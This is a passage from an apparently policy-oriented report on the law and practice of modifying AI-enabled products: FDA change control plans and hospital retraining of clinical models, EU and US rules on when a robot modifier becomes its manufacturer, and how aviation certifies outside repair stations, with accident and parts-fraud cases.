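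| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each update | Use images from at least ten hospitals; keep 500 collapsed lungs for testing only; require at least 90% detection overall and no drop of more than three percentage points in any listed group; release in stages and tell users what changed |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined, and how the protocol controls the risks | Better results on new machines, against the risk of missing cases on old ones; the group tests control that risk |

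The current model detects 450 of the 500 collapsed lungs in the test set, or 90%, and the retrained one detects 460, or 92%. But among the 100 test patients who were X-rayed lying in bed, the current model detects 84 collapsed lungs and the retrained one only 78. That drop of six percentage points breaks the protocol, so the manufacturer cannot release the update under the plan. It can retrain the model with more bedside images and test it again.

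The plan protects bedside patients only because somebody listed them as a group. A regulator could better protect unlisted groups by also requiring a case-by-case comparison of the old and new models.

The FDA authorises a plan as part of an application to market a device, so a hospital cannot simply file one for a device it has bought. It could hold a plan if it obtained clearance for its own altered version of the device, as Iconocare did for its scissors. A third party could do the same, and might be the only one able to if the manufacturer has abandoned the product, as happened with the Argus II eye implant. Iconocare could buy used scissors and test them on a bench, but a firm that wanted to retrain an X-ray model would need the model's weights, a way to load new ones and enough labelled images to satisfy the FDA. No US repair law obliges the manufacturer to provide these.

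A more practical option would be for the manufacturer to include hospitals in its own plan. The guidance allows local adaptations, in which the model changes differently at each site. A hospital or contractor could supply the data and run the tests, while the manufacturer remained responsible for the result. Hospitals would get a model suited to their patients, but they would still depend on the manufacturer, which could charge for the service or decline to offer it.

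### Retraining on a hospital's own patients

Hospitals want to adjust models because the same model can perform very differently at different sites. Patients differ in age and illness, and hospitals use different scanners and laboratory tests and keep records differently.

Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital records software, sold a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and published the results in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021. The model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported and the 50% expected from guessing. At the alarm threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alarms for 18% of all patients. Epic later overhauled the model and advised hospitals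 to train it on their own data before using it, according to the health news site STAT.

A model can also learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. In a 2018 study in PLOS Medicine, Zech and colleagues trained a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. On new images from those systems, it ranked a patient with pneumonia above a patient without it 93% of the time, but at a third system it did so only 82% of the time. This was partly because pneumonia was far more common at one of the first two systems, so the model could score well by identifying where an image came from.

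The least invasive repair a hospital can make is to rescale the model's output, which statisticians call recalibration. Suppose the model gives a group of patients a 20% risk of kidney failure, but their actual risk is only 10%. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% risk equals odds of 0.25 and a 10% risk equals odds of about 0.11. The hospital can correct the overestimate by multiplying every patient's odds by 0.44, which lowers a predicted risk of 30% to 16% and one of 40% to 23%. If the alarm sounds at 20%, the patient originally rated at 30% no longer triggers it, but the one rated at 40% still does.

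Rescaling doesn't change the order in which the model ranks patients, so a hospital has to retrain the model if it wants to catch sick patients who are now ranked too low.

Yang, Soltan and Clifton studied models that screened patients for COVID-19 at four groups of English hospitals (npj Digital Medicine, 2022). They compared using a model from elsewhere unchanged, adjusting only its decision threshold with local data, and fine-tuning it on local patients' data. All three approaches worked well enough to be clinically useful, but fine-tuning worked best. Local data can therefore improve a model's performance, at least for a common disease that a reliable test can confirm.

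Retraining can also make a model worse because the old version worked. For example, suppose a model warns doctors about patients with low blood pressure, and the doctors save most of them. The hospital's new records include the patients' survival but not the warning's role in it, so low blood pressure seems fairly harmless. A model retrained on those records learns to rate low blood pressure as less dangerous, and may not warn doctors about the next such patient.

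In a 2023 study in the Annals of Internal Medicine, Vaid and colleagues used about 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two US health systems to simulate retraining models on patients whose care the models' warnings had affected. After one round of retraining, models that predicted death lost between 9% and 39% of their specificity, the share of survivors they correctly classed as low-risk. The size of the loss depended on the simulations' assumptions about how often doctors acted on the warnings and how well treatment worked. As a simple precaution, a hospital can record which patients the model flagged and what staff did about it, so that whoever retrains the model can allow for the treatment.

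A small hospital may have too few confirmed cases to tell whether retraining has made a model somewhat better or somewhat worse. If it has only 50 cases and the retrained model detects 40 of them, the measured detection rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. Several hospitals could pool their test cases, or the manufacturer could run the retrained model on its larger test set.

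Since 2016, US law has not counted certain programs that advise clinicians as medical devices, provided that they do not analyse images or signals and the clinician can check the basis for the advice. A hospital can retrain such a program without becoming a remanufacturer. Software that analyses X-rays or heart signals is a device, and retraining it to perform differently fits the FDA's definition of remanufacturing.

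It is much less certain whether the FDA would act against a hospital that retrained a model only for its own patients. The agency does not regulate the practice of medicine, and its rules exempt licensed practitioners from registering as manufacturers if they alter devices solely for use in their own practice. But the exemption long predates trained models and was written for individual doctors and dentists, so a hospital group with 40 sites could not safely rely on it. A hospital that supplied its retrained model to others would have an even weaker case. In the EU, an organization that makes a substantial change to a device can also take on a manufacturer's duties.

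## Robots and the point at which a modifier becomes the manufacturer

A hospital that retrains a scanner's model is changing a finished product, but an industrial robot arm usually reaches its buyer unfinished. It can move, but somebody still has to add a gripper, a task and protection for the people around it. Modification is therefore normal in this sector, and the law has to define when someone who changes a robot takes on the manufacturer's duties.

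### From a bare arm to a working robot

A robot arm's manufacturer typically sells it to an integrator, a firm that adds the gripper, sensors, program and safeguards for a particular job. The owner then runs the robot for years and changes it as the work changes. In the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, Part 1 addresses manufacturers and Part 2 addresses integrators, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025). Servo Dynamics' *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit* explains that a "robot application" includes the gripper, the intended use, the programming and the objects the robot handles. An integrator's assessment of an arm for moving cardboard boxes therefore doesn't cover using it to move sheet metal.

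Owners can increasingly retrain robots too. In February 2025 Physical Intelligence released the weights of its robot model π0 and reported that 1 to 20 hours of recorded demonstrations had been enough to fine-tune it for a variety of tasks. A warehouse could record that much in a few days and would then be doing an integrator's job, possibly without the training for it.

Home robots have no integrator. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for household chores. When NEO cannot do a chore, a remote operator can guide it, which also produces training data. The manufacturer retrains the robot, but nobody visits the home to assess its stairs, pets and children.

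### Safety functions outside the model

Industrial robots have safety functions that do not depend on the model. A separate safety controller, usually with duplicated sensors and circuits, measures the arm's position and speed and stops the arm if either exceeds a limit. It can also limit force. A protective stop happens automatically, for example when a scanner detects someone approaching, while an emergency stop needs a person to press a button. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* says the 2025 edition of Part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in 2011. ANSI, the US standards body, lists other additions, including cybersecurity requirements and a test of the maximum force that smaller robots can exert.

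These functions work only if their settings match the robot. Suppose a floor scanner stops an arm when someone comes too close. The calculation assumes that people walk at 1.6 metres a second, the arm moves towards them at 1 metre a second, and the system takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop the arm. The person covers 0.64 metres and the arm covers 0.25, so the scanner must detect people at least 0.89 metres away, plus a margin for measurement error and outstretched arms. If a heavier gripper raises the stopping time to 0.5 seconds, that minimum grows to 1.31 metres before the margin is added. A detection distance of 1.1 metres, which was adequate before the change, is now too short, even though nobody has altered the scanner or the model.

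A robot that hands things to people can't be kept away from them. IDEC, which sells automation equipment, notes that the 2025 standard has replaced the term "collaborative robot" with references to collaborative tasks, in which the robot and a person work in the same safeguarded space. The same arm can do both collaborative and ordinary tasks, and retraining can turn one kind of task into the other.

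For collaborative tasks, integrators often limit how hard the robot can press. ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification absorbed into the new edition, suggested a maximum of 140 newtons for clamping a hand and 65 for a face. But a force limit doesn't limit pressure, which depends on what the robot is holding. A force of 140 newtons produces a pressure of 14 newtons per square centimetre through a flat surface of 10 square centimetres, but 2,800 through a blade's edge of 0.05 square centimetres, about ten times what the specification allowed for a hand.

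Speed and force limits also don't stop a robot from handing someone a scalding cup or a bottle of the wrong chemical, or from letting go before the person has a grip. A robot could carry out the unsafe handovers in Chen and colleagues' experiments without exceeding any of these limits. Preventing them depends on the model, or on extra sensors and rules designed for the particular task.

Stopping a humanoid can be dangerous. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, requires a normal stop to cut the energy supply to the motors once the machine has stopped. A robot that balances on two legs would then fall, perhaps onto the person the stop was meant to protect. The regulation also allows a stop that leaves the power on if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition. This suits humanoids better but depends on the balancing software still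 working. In 2025 an ISO group was drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must balance actively.

There is little public evidence on how often humanoids hurt people. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid company Figure, sued the company, alleging that it had dismissed him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure denied this and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. His claim concerns what the robots could do, so it gives no injury rate. Security is better documented. In September 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several Unitree robots, including a humanoid, that let a nearby attacker take full control of the robot's computer. A safety function offers little protection if it runs on a computer that an attacker,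 or a careless modifier, can reprogram.

### Three European tests

Three EU laws bear on who answers for a modified robot, and each has its own test.

| Law | When a modifier takes on a manufacturer's role | Current position for robots |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change; it creates a hazard or increases a risk; and it requires either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
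| AI Act, Articles 3(23), 25 and 43(4) | The original assessment did not foresee the change, which affects compliance with the rules for high-risk AI or alters the intended purpose | Since July 2026, these articles no longer cover robots that count as machinery |
| Product Liability Directive | Safety law classes the change as substantial; if safety law has no test, the change must alter performance, purpose or type in an unforeseen way and also alter or raise the risk | Covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 |

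IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that four manufacturers' trade associations asked to delay parts of the Machinery Regulation, the AI provisions by at least 24 months and the cybersecurity ones until 11 December 2027. The European Trade Union Confederation objected that outside assessment was crucial for machines that rely on AI for safety. By March 2026 the associations had dropped the AI request without giving a reason. In August, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) still gave 20 January 2027 as the regulation's start date.

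The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery from the AI Act's first list of products to its second. From 2 August 2028, products on the first list, which still includes medical devices, must meet the act's high-risk rules directly. Only a few of the act's articles apply to products on the second list, and each sector's own laws are meant to supply the AI requirements. Cars were already on the second list, so a workshop that retrained a braking model would be subject to vehicle law rather than Articles 25 and 43(4). KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says that lawmakers introduced the machinery change at short notice and that it remained contentious for a long time.

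In the move, robot modifiers lost a useful right to technical information and testing access. Under the amended text, which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* reproduces, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk AI system becomes its provider, the act's term for the company responsible for it. The original provider is no longer responsible for that system, but must give the new provider sufficient technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. Trade secrets remain protected.

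After a substantial modification, Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, a procedure to show that the product meets the rules, even if the modified system stays with the same user. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider set out in the original assessment do not count as substantial. This rule resembles the FDA's change control plans for medical devices.

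The European Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The European Union's omnibus lists the parts of the AI Act that the requirements must reflect, including risk management, data quality, documentation, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The list omits Article 25, so unless the Commission finds another way to include it, a firm that retrains a robot could take on a manufacturer's duties without gaining a right to the original developer's help.

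Even these future requirements may apply to few robots at first. A UK government memorandum in *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, explains the two conditions for high-risk machinery. The AI must either serve a safety purpose or endanger people if it fails, and the machine must belong to a category for which the Machinery Regulation provides outside assessment. The UK government thinks relatively few machines currently meet both conditions. An ordinary robot arm is not in any listed category, so a model that controls one to hand over tools could be dangerous when it fails and still not be high-risk in law.

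One listed category covers machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions. The trade associations complained that nobody had clarified what "self-evolving" means. The term might cover only models that keep learning in use, or also models that stay fixed after training.

A robot's model may also be built on a large general-purpose vision-language model, whose provider has its own documentation duties under the AI Act. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that fine-tuning such a model does not always make the modifier its provider, and that neither the act nor the Commission's guidelines specify who must update the documentation when it does not. A few hours of fine-tuning by a warehouse would almost certainly be too little to make the warehouse the provider, so the next repairer might receive documentation that describes the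 original model rather than the fine-tuned one the robot now runs.

### A warehouse changes its robot

Suppose a warehouse firm in Germany buys a new robot cell in March 2027. The cell moves boxes, and a floor scanner stops the arm if anyone comes within 1.1 metres. The arm's manufacturer sold the arm as partly completed machinery, meaning it cannot yet do a specific job. The manufacturer must supply assembly instructions and a declaration covering the requirements the arm itself can meet. The integrator is the manufacturer of the complete cell, so it assesses the risks, declares that the cell meets the regulation and attaches the CE mark. The warehouse firm must follow the instructions and, as an employer, keep the equipment safe for its workers.

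The firm first replaces the gripper. Fitting an identical spare is servicing and changes nobody's duties. Fitting a heavier gripper that the integrator's manual allows is a change the manufacturer foresaw, so the integrator remains responsible for the cell as long as the firm follows the manual's instructions for resetting the scanner.

If the manual does not mention the heavier gripper, the firm has to apply the test itself. The longer stopping distance increases an existing risk. If the firm can remove that risk by widening the scanner's zone to 1.5 metres, the modification is probably not substantial, because the firm has changed a setting without adding a protective device. If the scanner cannot cover that distance and the firm has to wire a second one into the safety controller, the modification is probably substantial, and the firm becomes the manufacturer of the altered cell. The AI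 Act does not affect the result, both because the model is unchanged and because the cell is machinery.

The same threshold applies to liability. The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, without proof of negligence, and it now treats software as a product. After a minor gripper change, the integrator and the manufacturers of the arm and gripper are each liable for defects in what they supplied. The directive's recitals exclude repairers who make no substantial modification, although national negligence law still applies to careless work.

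Next the firm retrains the robot to hand parcels to workers. The scanner would stop the arm every time a worker reached for a parcel, so the firm must reprogram the safety controller to let people approach. It also adds force limits and a sensor that detects hands. This modification is substantial because the integrator did not plan for it and it creates a risk of crushed fingers that requires a new protective device linked to the safety controls.

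Under Article 18 of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, the firm now has a manufacturer's duties for the affected machinery. It must assess the risks, write instructions, keep technical documentation for ten years, declare on its sole responsibility that the machine complies, and apply the right assessment procedure. It can do the assessment itself unless the machine falls into a listed category. If the hand detector uses a "self-evolving" model to decide when to stop the arm, an outside body must assess that system. The firm has these duties even if it uses the robot only in its own warehouse. If a contractor does the retraining, the contractor probably "carries out" the modification, and the two should settle this in their contract before work starts.

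Until Europe has standards for AI in machinery, Taylor Wessing (2026) advises basing the risk assessment on current technical standards and taking account of the latest science to avoid liability. The firm modifying the robot also needs to know how the model fails, for instance whether it releases a parcel early when a worker wears gloves. The integrator or the model's developer may already have test results on this, but the Machinery Regulation does not require either to share them.

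The retraining can also make the firm a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, if it then makes the robot available on the market or puts it into service. A company that sells the retrained robot has clearly done so. Courts will have to decide whether the same is true of a firm that only keeps using its own robot. A modifier escapes liability if it proves that the defect lies in a part its work did not affect. This defence suits a firm that changed the gripper on a robot whose elbow joint later failed. It is much weaker after retraining, because the modifier would have to show that the retraining did not affect the faulty behaviour.

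The Machinery Regulation's test can also miss a dangerous change. Suppose the cell already handed parcels to people, with force limits, and the firm retrains it to hand over box cutters as well. This creates a serious new hazard, but the best precaution may be to teach the robot to offer the handle or to store the cutters in a sheath. Neither requires a new protective device or a change to the safety controls. On a literal reading, the modification is therefore not substantial, and the integrator is still the manufacturer of a robot performing a task the integrator never assessed. The employer's general duties still apply, but no one has to repeat the conformity assessment. Lawmakers could close this gap by adding a change of task to the test, just as the AI Act's definition includes a change of intended purpose.

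Private owners who modify their own machine for their own use don't take on the manufacturer's duties, even when the changes are substantial. Someone who retrains their home humanoid to lift a child out of the bath is therefore exempt, but a repair shop that did the same for a customer would not be.

### American courts and insurers

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 18. An owner who changes an industrial robot does not normally have to certify it again, so courts often consider who was responsible for the change only after someone is hurt. Under a traditional rule, a seller is strictly liable (liable without proof of carelessness) only if the product reached the user without substantial change. States differ on later alterations, but courts in many states consider whether the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen the change. A company that advertises its robot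 as easy to retrain would have more difficulty arguing that it could not have foreseen retraining.

In two cases, New York's highest court ruled on altered machine guards. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine to speed up production, and a worker's hand went through it. The court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design because it had sold a safe machine that someone else had substantially altered. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a 17-year-old lost his hand and lower forearm in a meat grinder after his employer had removed the guard. The court held that a manufacturer may have to warn users about the danger of such an alteration, even when the alteration defeats a design claim. A robot manufacturer that knows a common kind of retraining weakens a safety behaviour would therefore be unwise not to warn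 users.

These cases are hard to apply to a retrained robot because a change to a model's parameters is not visible the way a hole in a gate is. US workers' compensation law pays injured employees without proof of fault but usually stops them from suing their employer. A worker hurt by a robot that the employer retrained may therefore sue the manufacturer, the integrator or an outside retraining firm instead. An independent repairer can be more exposed to lawsuits than a warehouse that does the same work on its own robot.

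Insurers can ask questions before an accident. An underwriter will typically want the written risk assessment, evidence that the cell meets ISO 10218 or its American version, maintenance records, and the contract that sets out who pays if the robot injures someone. For a retrained robot, a sensible insurer would also want the date and version of each model and the results of tests after each change. Cover is still uncertain. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. These concern systems that create content or responses, and it is unclear whether that includes a model that outputs movements. A small firm should get its insurer's answer in writing before it retrains a robot.

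### The cost of answering for a change

The obvious objection to treating modifiers as manufacturers is that only large companies can afford it, because much of the cost is fixed. A €30,000 assessment adds €30 per robot for a manufacturer that sells 1,000 identical robots, but the full €30,000 for a repairer who modifies only one. The trade associations that sought a delay put the cost of complying with the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity rules at more than €1 million per platform, according to IBF Solutions. That estimate comes from companies that wanted more time and covers whole product lines, so it is a poor guide to the cost of altering one cell, but it does suggest why a five-person workshop might turn the work away.

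The objection is overstated, because the duties do not apply to a workshop that replaces a worn joint, reloads the original model or fits a gripper that the manual allows. Even after a substantial modification, they cover only the affected machinery, and the modifier can often do the assessment itself. Where an outside body must be involved, the regulation allows that body to examine a single machine, so the modifier need not set up a quality system meant for mass production.

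The case for giving a modifier the manufacturer's duties is strongest when retraining changes what a robot does around people. The integrator in the warehouse example did not plan for the robot to hand parcels to workers, and holding it responsible for those handovers would give every manufacturer a good reason to lock its models. The workers did not choose the change. The firm that retrained the robot knows what it now does, can test it, and benefits from the change. If the firm cannot afford to test whether the robot could crush a worker's fingers, it should not use the robot to hand out parcels.

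Small firms have a stronger complaint about lack of access to information than about the responsibility they take on. A modifier without the original test results must recreate them, which may cost more than the retraining. The company that holds the results could copy them for almost nothing. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk medical AI to share such material with whoever lawfully takes over their role. Extending that duty to robots would reduce small firms' costs while holding their work to the same standard.

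## How aviation certifies outside repairers

Aircraft manufacturers in the United States must already share technical material with the outside firms that maintain their products. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, licenses those firms. A workshop applies to the FAA, not the manufacturer, for a repair station certificate, which allows it to maintain aircraft parts and approve them for use again. About 5,000 workshops worldwide hold these certificates. Some belong to manufacturers or airlines, but many are independent.

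### One sensor in a repair station

An angle-of-attack sensor is a small vane on the side of an airliner's nose that turns with the airflow. Flight computers use its position to estimate how close the wing is to stalling, which is when it loses much of its lift. Suppose the readings from an airliner's two vanes differ by three degrees. The airline's mechanic fits a spare and sends the faulty vane to an independent repair station.

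The station first checks that its certificate covers this model. eCFR's *Part 145—Repair Stations*, a continuously updated online version of the rules, lists ratings for airframes, engines, propellers, radios, instruments and accessories. The FAA can limit a rating to a single make and model. A station with a limited rating may keep a list of the models it can handle, but it can add one only after documenting that it has the tools, technical data and trained staff for the job.

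A technician then mounts the vane on a test rig, turns it to known angles and checks the output against the maintenance manual. If the manual allows an error of half a degree and the vane reads 13 degrees when the rig holds it at 10, the technician replaces the worn position sensor inside and repeats the whole test. The station must calibrate the rig beforehand and use either the one the manufacturer recommends or an equivalent that the FAA accepts.

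eCFR's *Part 43—Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, Rebuilding, and Alteration* counts the calibration or repair of an instrument as a major repair. The station may approve a major repair only if it followed approved technical data, a stricter test than the "acceptable" data that will do for smaller jobs. The work must leave the part in a condition "at least equal to its original or properly altered condition".

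In the United States, the supervisor and the person who signs for the work need personal licences, but not every technician does. An inspector examines the vane, and an authorised employee signs the maintenance release. This signature, known as the return to service, approves the part to fly again and covers only the work performed. The signer is therefore responsible for the new position sensor and the calibration, but not for the vane's original design. The airline's own mechanic signs separately for installing the vane.

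A certified repair station must keep its records for at least two years and report any serious defect to the FAA within 96 hours of finding it. It may send some work to an uncertified contractor, but must stay in charge of that work and check the result by test or inspection. It may not have contractors maintain a whole aircraft and only sign off on it.

### The duty to supply instructions

The station in this example depends on the manual. Under eCFR's *Instructions for continued airworthiness and manufacturer's maintenance manuals having airworthiness limitations sections*, a company that applied for approval of an aircraft, engine or propeller design after 28 January 1981 must give the owner complete maintenance instructions. It must also make them available to anyone the regulations require to follow them. Most repair laws give outsiders only what dealers already have, but this duty applies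 even if the manufacturer has no dealers.

The FAA explained the duty's limits in a 2012 letter to the Aeronautical Repair Station Association (ARSA). According to the letter, *Request for Legal Interpretation Concerning Availability of Component Maintenance Manuals*, a manufacturer may not reserve its instructions for a few favoured workshops, and the FAA "would not view favorably" a refusal based on trade secrets. The manufacturer may charge a reasonable fee, but the FAA declined to say how much would be unreasonable. In 2013 a propeller workshop complained that manufacturers were reserving mandatory inspections for their own facilities. The FAA replied in *Request for Legal Interpretation* (2014) that manufacturers could not do this, and that the agency could issue orders or fines.

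The duty has a large gap for components. If the aircraft's instructions only call for replacing a faulty component, the duty does not cover the component manufacturer's repair manual. The maker of the angle-of-attack sensor might therefore be free to withhold its manual from the station.

A repair station can demand instructions only when it has work that requires them, but it must have its technical data in place when the FAA inspects it for a rating. A new station may therefore need a customer before it can get the manual required for its rating. In its letter, the FAA says that the rule exists for safety and was not meant to supply manuals to everyone who wants to enter the repair business.

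ARSA's *ICA Efforts* accuses the FAA of a double standard for strictly requiring workshops to follow the instructions while being slow to make manufacturers supply them. A US court ruled in December 2017 that the FAA has discretion over whether to enforce the requirement on manufacturers, so a workshop cannot compel it to. An FAA committee set up in 2024 to review the problem issued its final report in September 2026. Two months later, the FAA dropped a rule on manuals that burdened small repair shops, according to Gayed (2026), in *The FAA Fixed a 1989 Inspection Rule*. This may be the requirement to keep manufacturers' data current, which ARSA had petitioned against in 2019. Comoglio (2026) reports in *FAA Final Rule Opens New Inspection Options for Single-Engine Turbines* that the changes take effect on 11 January 2027.

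### Approved parts and the CFM agreement

Companies other than the original manufacturer can also make replacement parts for aircraft. In the United States they need a parts manufacturer approval, usually obtained by showing through tests and calculations that their part is as good as the original. Manufacturers have sometimes discouraged the use of these parts through the terms on which they supply manuals. ARSA's *FAA Releases Final ICA Policy* reports that in 2012 the FAA said it would not accept terms that restrict the use of instructions on products with FAA-approved replacement parts.

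The airlines won broader terms through competition law. CFM International, a joint venture of GE and the French company Safran, makes the CFM56 engine, which powered about 13,400 single-aisle aircraft in 2018. The European Commission had been asking whether manufacturers were abusing their dominance in parts and services, according to AIN's *IATA, CFM Reach Competition Settlement* (2018). The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, filed a formal complaint in March 2016 and withdrew it in July 2018 after CFM agreed to change its practices (IATA, 2018), though CFM admitted no violation.

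Certified overhaul shops now pay nothing for CFM's engine manual and may use it on engines that contain other companies' parts. CFM must honour its warranty unless its own engineering analysis shows that one of those parts caused the failure, and it must give the customer the findings. CFM may not remove published repairs from the manual without a technical reason. A shop or airline with a complaint goes first to a liaison officer at CFM. If they cannot settle it within 45 working days, the shop or airline can ask an independent trustee for a non-binding opinion or start binding arbitration, which can lead to damages, according to a guide by IATA (2019).

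Under IATA's *Corrective Plans and Contractual Penalties*, CFM can still decide on commercial grounds whether to license part repairs that the manual does not fully describe. But it must sell those repairs to any workshop that asks, so competitors can buy the finished work without learning how to do it.

In January 2026, IATA (2026) announced that the agreement would run until February 2033. CFM's chief executive said that close to 40 shops competed to overhaul the CFM56 and that CFM did only about a third of the work. He also said CFM had pioneered this open market, so these figures do not show how much the agreement changed. The industry's wider problems remain, and IATA estimates that supply shortages and an ageing fleet added $5.7 billion to airlines' engine leasing and maintenance costs in 2025.

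Aircraft owners may refuse a part even if regulators have approved it. IATA (2025) surveyed airlines about approved alternative parts and found that the biggest obstacle to using them was restrictions imposed by aircraft leasing companies.

An agreement like CFM's requires customers with bargaining power. IATA, whose members carried 82% of the world's air traffic in 2018, could take its complaint to a competition regulator with power over the manufacturer. Drivers and small clinics lack comparable bargaining power, so they depend more on legislation.

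### Repair, alteration and outside designers

Aviation law calls a modification an alteration. A repair station may make alterations, but it needs an approved design for any major one, and its certificate does not authorize it to approve that design.

FAA rules treat loading approved software differently from changing it. Pilots may update some navigation databases from the flight deck without tools, and the FAA does not count this as maintenance. A repair station can load the approved version of a flight computer's software, check that the part number is right for that aircraft, run the specified tests and sign for the work. Changing even one stall-warning threshold in the program would alter the computer's basic design, which Part 43 treats as a major alteration unless the manufacturer recommended the change or the FAA ordered it.

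An outside company that wants to make a major change to an aircraft's design can apply for a supplemental type certificate. It defines the change, agrees with the FAA on which safety requirements apply, and shows by analysis, ground tests and usually flight tests that the altered aircraft meets them. The original manufacturer doesn't have to consent. Once the FAA has issued the certificate, workshops can install the change on other aircraft of that type with the outside company's written permission. Garmin, for example, sells digital autopilots that workshops fit to old Cessna 172s under such a certificate.

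The certificate holder takes on some of a manufacturer's duties. It must report certain failures to the FAA and supply maintenance instructions for its modification. A workshop can therefore repair Garmin's autopilot without guessing how it differs from the equipment Cessna installed.

DO-178C, the software standard that the FAA and its European counterpart recognise, sets 71 objectives for programs whose failure could be catastrophic. Developers trace each requirement through the design and code to the tests, and show that the tests exercise every decision in the code. After a change, they work out what else it could affect and retest those parts. Outsiders without the source code and these records would find it very hard to change an existing program, so adding separate equipment, as Garmin does, is usually more practical.

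### Audits, accidents and forged certificates

Government auditors have found many faults at repair stations. In 2003 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general visited 21 stations that worked for airlines and found discrepancies at 18 of them, including outdated manuals and improper parts and equipment. Weak supervision was part of the problem. At one large airline, FAA inspectors had inspected in-house maintenance 400 times but repair stations only seven times, though they did nearly half of the airline's maintenance. A follow-up in 2013 again found lapses in training, tool calibration and paperwork.

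A discrepancy can be anything from a missing date to a dangerous repair, so these audits do not give an accident rate. The inspector general found that major US airlines spent 64% of their maintenance budgets on outside work in 2007, up from 37% in 1996. Fatal airline accidents became rarer over the same period. Better aircraft and training contributed to this, but if outside maintenance were very dangerous, such a large shift would probably have shown up in the accident record.

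The crash of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 involved both a badly repaired sensor and badly designed software. The Boeing 737 MAX had a second-hand angle-of-attack sensor repaired by Xtra Aerospace, a Florida repair station. Indonesia's investigators concluded that Xtra had probably miscalibrated it by 21 degrees. Xtra had used an alternative test instrument without written instructions, and a switch in the wrong position could have introduced the error. The investigators could not confirm that the airline's engineers had properly tested the sensor after fitting it.

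Boeing's software relied on that one sensor, so it then repeatedly pushed the nose down, and all 189 people on board died. Five months later, a second 737 MAX crashed after the same software acted on false sensor data, this time without a faulty outside repair. Boeing's design is therefore more to blame than the workshop's mistake. But the case shows that a calibration can appear successful and still leave a safety function with false data, as could happen in a car with a misaimed camera.

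The FAA revoked Xtra's certificate in October 2019, partly because the company had repaired parts that were not properly on its list of parts it could repair. The FAA could stop the company from working because it had licensed the company and could inspect its records. But the revocation came a year after the crash, and nobody had caught the error before the sensor left the shop.

A signature is also reliable only if the work has been properly checked. Before ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire in 1996, killing 110 people, workers at the repair station SabreTech had signed cards falsely stating that they had fitted safety caps to old oxygen generators. In January 2003, a contractor's mechanic skipped steps while adjusting the elevator cables of an Air Midwest commuter aircraft, and the adjustment cut the elevator's downward travel roughly in half. The aircraft crashed two days later, killing 21.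 Investigators found that a complete functional check after the work would have revealed the fault, but the manual did not require one for that job.

Airlines' own staff make fatal mistakes too. Poor lubrication by Alaska Airlines' mechanics led to the crash of Flight 261, which killed 88 people in 2000. These accidents show where checks failed, but we cannot use a few crashes to compare the safety of in-house and outside maintenance.

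A fraud by AOG Technics, a British parts trader, exposed a weakness in the parts supply, outside the repair stations. From January 2019 to July 2023, the company sold more than 60,000 engine parts, worth £6.9 million, with forged release certificates, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*. Its director, Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, altered genuine certificates on his home computer and invented employees to sign emails and documents. Most of the parts were for the CFM56 engine. The buyers included repair shops as well as airlines (Aviation Week's *AOG Technics Fraudster Gets Prison Sentence*, 2026).

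The fraud ended after an engineer at the Portuguese airline TAP became suspicious and the airline asked Safran whether a certificate was genuine. Regulators issued alerts and airlines grounded aircraft around the world. The parts cost about £115 each on average, but the losses to airlines and manufacturers exceeded £39.3 million, nearly six times what AOG had charged. In February 2026, Zamora received a sentence of four years and eight months.

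The case is weak evidence against approved parts from other makers, because AOG's forgeries made its parts appear to come directly from the original manufacturers. It shows that a licensed workshop can install a bad part in good faith if it cannot verify the paperwork. Digital signatures would make this kind of forgery much harder, since Zamora could have copied Safran's logo but not its secret key. A model file is easier to check than an engine part, because a workshop can confirm that its copy is exactly the file the manufacturer or regulator signed, while a signed certificate for a metal part can still end up attached to the wrong part.

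### Machine learning in aircraft

The certified systems that fly airliners still make little use of trained models. DO-178C assumes that developers can trace a program's behaviour to written requirements, but nobody can trace a single parameter of a neural network to the requirement to recognise a runway in fog.

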